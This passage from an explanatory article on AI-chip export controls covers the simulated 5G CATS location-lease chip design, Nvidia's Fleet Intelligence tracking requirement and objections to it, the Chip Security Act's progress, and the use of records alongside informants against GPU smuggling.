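Rajaraman and colleagues want to reduce the timing uncertainty and make the chip act on the result. Their *5G CATS* design puts a 5G radio and a lock in the same package as the processor. Each approved data centre would have its own 5G cell, run by a licensed carrier rather than the chip's owner. Whenever the chip passes a location check, it gets a short lease to keep computing. If it fails, it stops when the lease runs out and restarts after the next successful check.

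The main difficulty is that honest replies take varying amounts of time. Every extra millisecond the verifier allows for a slow network adds about 100 km of uncertainty about distance. In the team's simulations, honest replies over ordinary 5G took between 27 and 57 ms. A low-delay form of 5G cut the spread to 2.6 ms, or about 260 km of uncertainty, and the simulated verifier then rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away. With ordinary 5G, it rejected every relayed reply only when the replies came from 2,000 km away.

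The verifier would also reject about one honest reply in a thousand, so it would flag a chip only after nine failures in its last 1,000 checks. If failures are independent, an honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged in each run of 1,000 checks. With a million chips in use, about one would still be wrongly flagged per run, so a flag should lead to questions rather than a penalty.

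Nobody has built this chip. The team simulated a single device on a network with no other traffic, but did not simulate the planned check against the carrier's records. The design requires new hardware, so it could not locate the A100s and H100s that smugglers have already moved.

### Nvidia's software and the objections to tracking

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

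The customer installs a small program on its servers. The program collects basic information about the chips and machines and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The customer can use the results to show BIS where its chips are. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the program is neither a GPS device nor a remote off switch. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it also uses communication delays to estimate location.

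This should help honest companies prove their honesty. Rajaraman and colleagues object that the server's owner controls the program and can turn it off. Nvidia could treat a shutdown as a warning sign, but it has not said what it will do to customers who don't comply (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). The requirement would have covered a company like Megaspeed, but it might not have covered Hao Global's suppliers in the United States or a server dealer such as Flying Tiger.

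Nvidia used to argue against building controls into chips. In August 2025 it said its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a serious objection to *5G CATS*, because a fault or an attack on the leasing system could stop a whole data centre. The objection applies much less to a signed reply, which gives the landmark server no control over the chip.

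These checks also raise privacy concerns. A data centre's customers may not want an American company to know where their machines are or how heavily they are used, and Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features (Vietnam Star). The timing check reveals little, since a 1,000 km circle is much less precise than the delivery address the seller already has. A program that sends operating data to Nvidia's cloud is more intrusive, and customers could reasonably ask for strict limits on what it collects and who sees it.

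The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group to which Nvidia belongs, has also doubted that tracking would work, calling the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked about it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's new requirement makes Foster's account more believable.

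### The Chip Security Act

Foster's Chip Security Act, the location-verification bill introduced in May 2025, would turn some of this into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding it to the final annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

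The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, twice as long as the original bill. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The bill's definition also allows periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, so Commerce could choose something weaker than the tracking requirement that press reports often describe. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an owner who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. Commerce could address this by requiring short-notice visits in its regulations. If it required only scheduled audits,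 the law would add little to the checks that the New York defendants allegedly arranged to pass.

### Using records and informants together

Even a perfect location check would show only that a chip was in the wrong place. The serial numbers of the Shanghai rack led to a Malaysian customer, but they don't show whether that customer sold the rack, lent it or was deceived. Someone at the company, or whoever moved the rack, has to explain that. Officials can use the record to decide whom to question, and a witness who knows they have the serial numbers has less reason to hope that a lie will work.

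Better detection should also make participants more willing to come forward. In the earlier example of a five-person scheme, if technical checks raised the chance of discovery from outside from 10 to 40 per cent, each silent member's risk of exposure would rise from 27 to 51 per cent. The reseller would then report in return for immunity, even without an award.

Informants help because officials can't inspect everything. A $3 billion gap in customs data between Malaysia and China doesn't show which buildings to inspect, but a freight forwarder who knows where the crates are can give the region's one export control officer an address to visit first. Even after the Singapore tip, police needed raids, bank statements and seized phones to work out who had promised what to whom.
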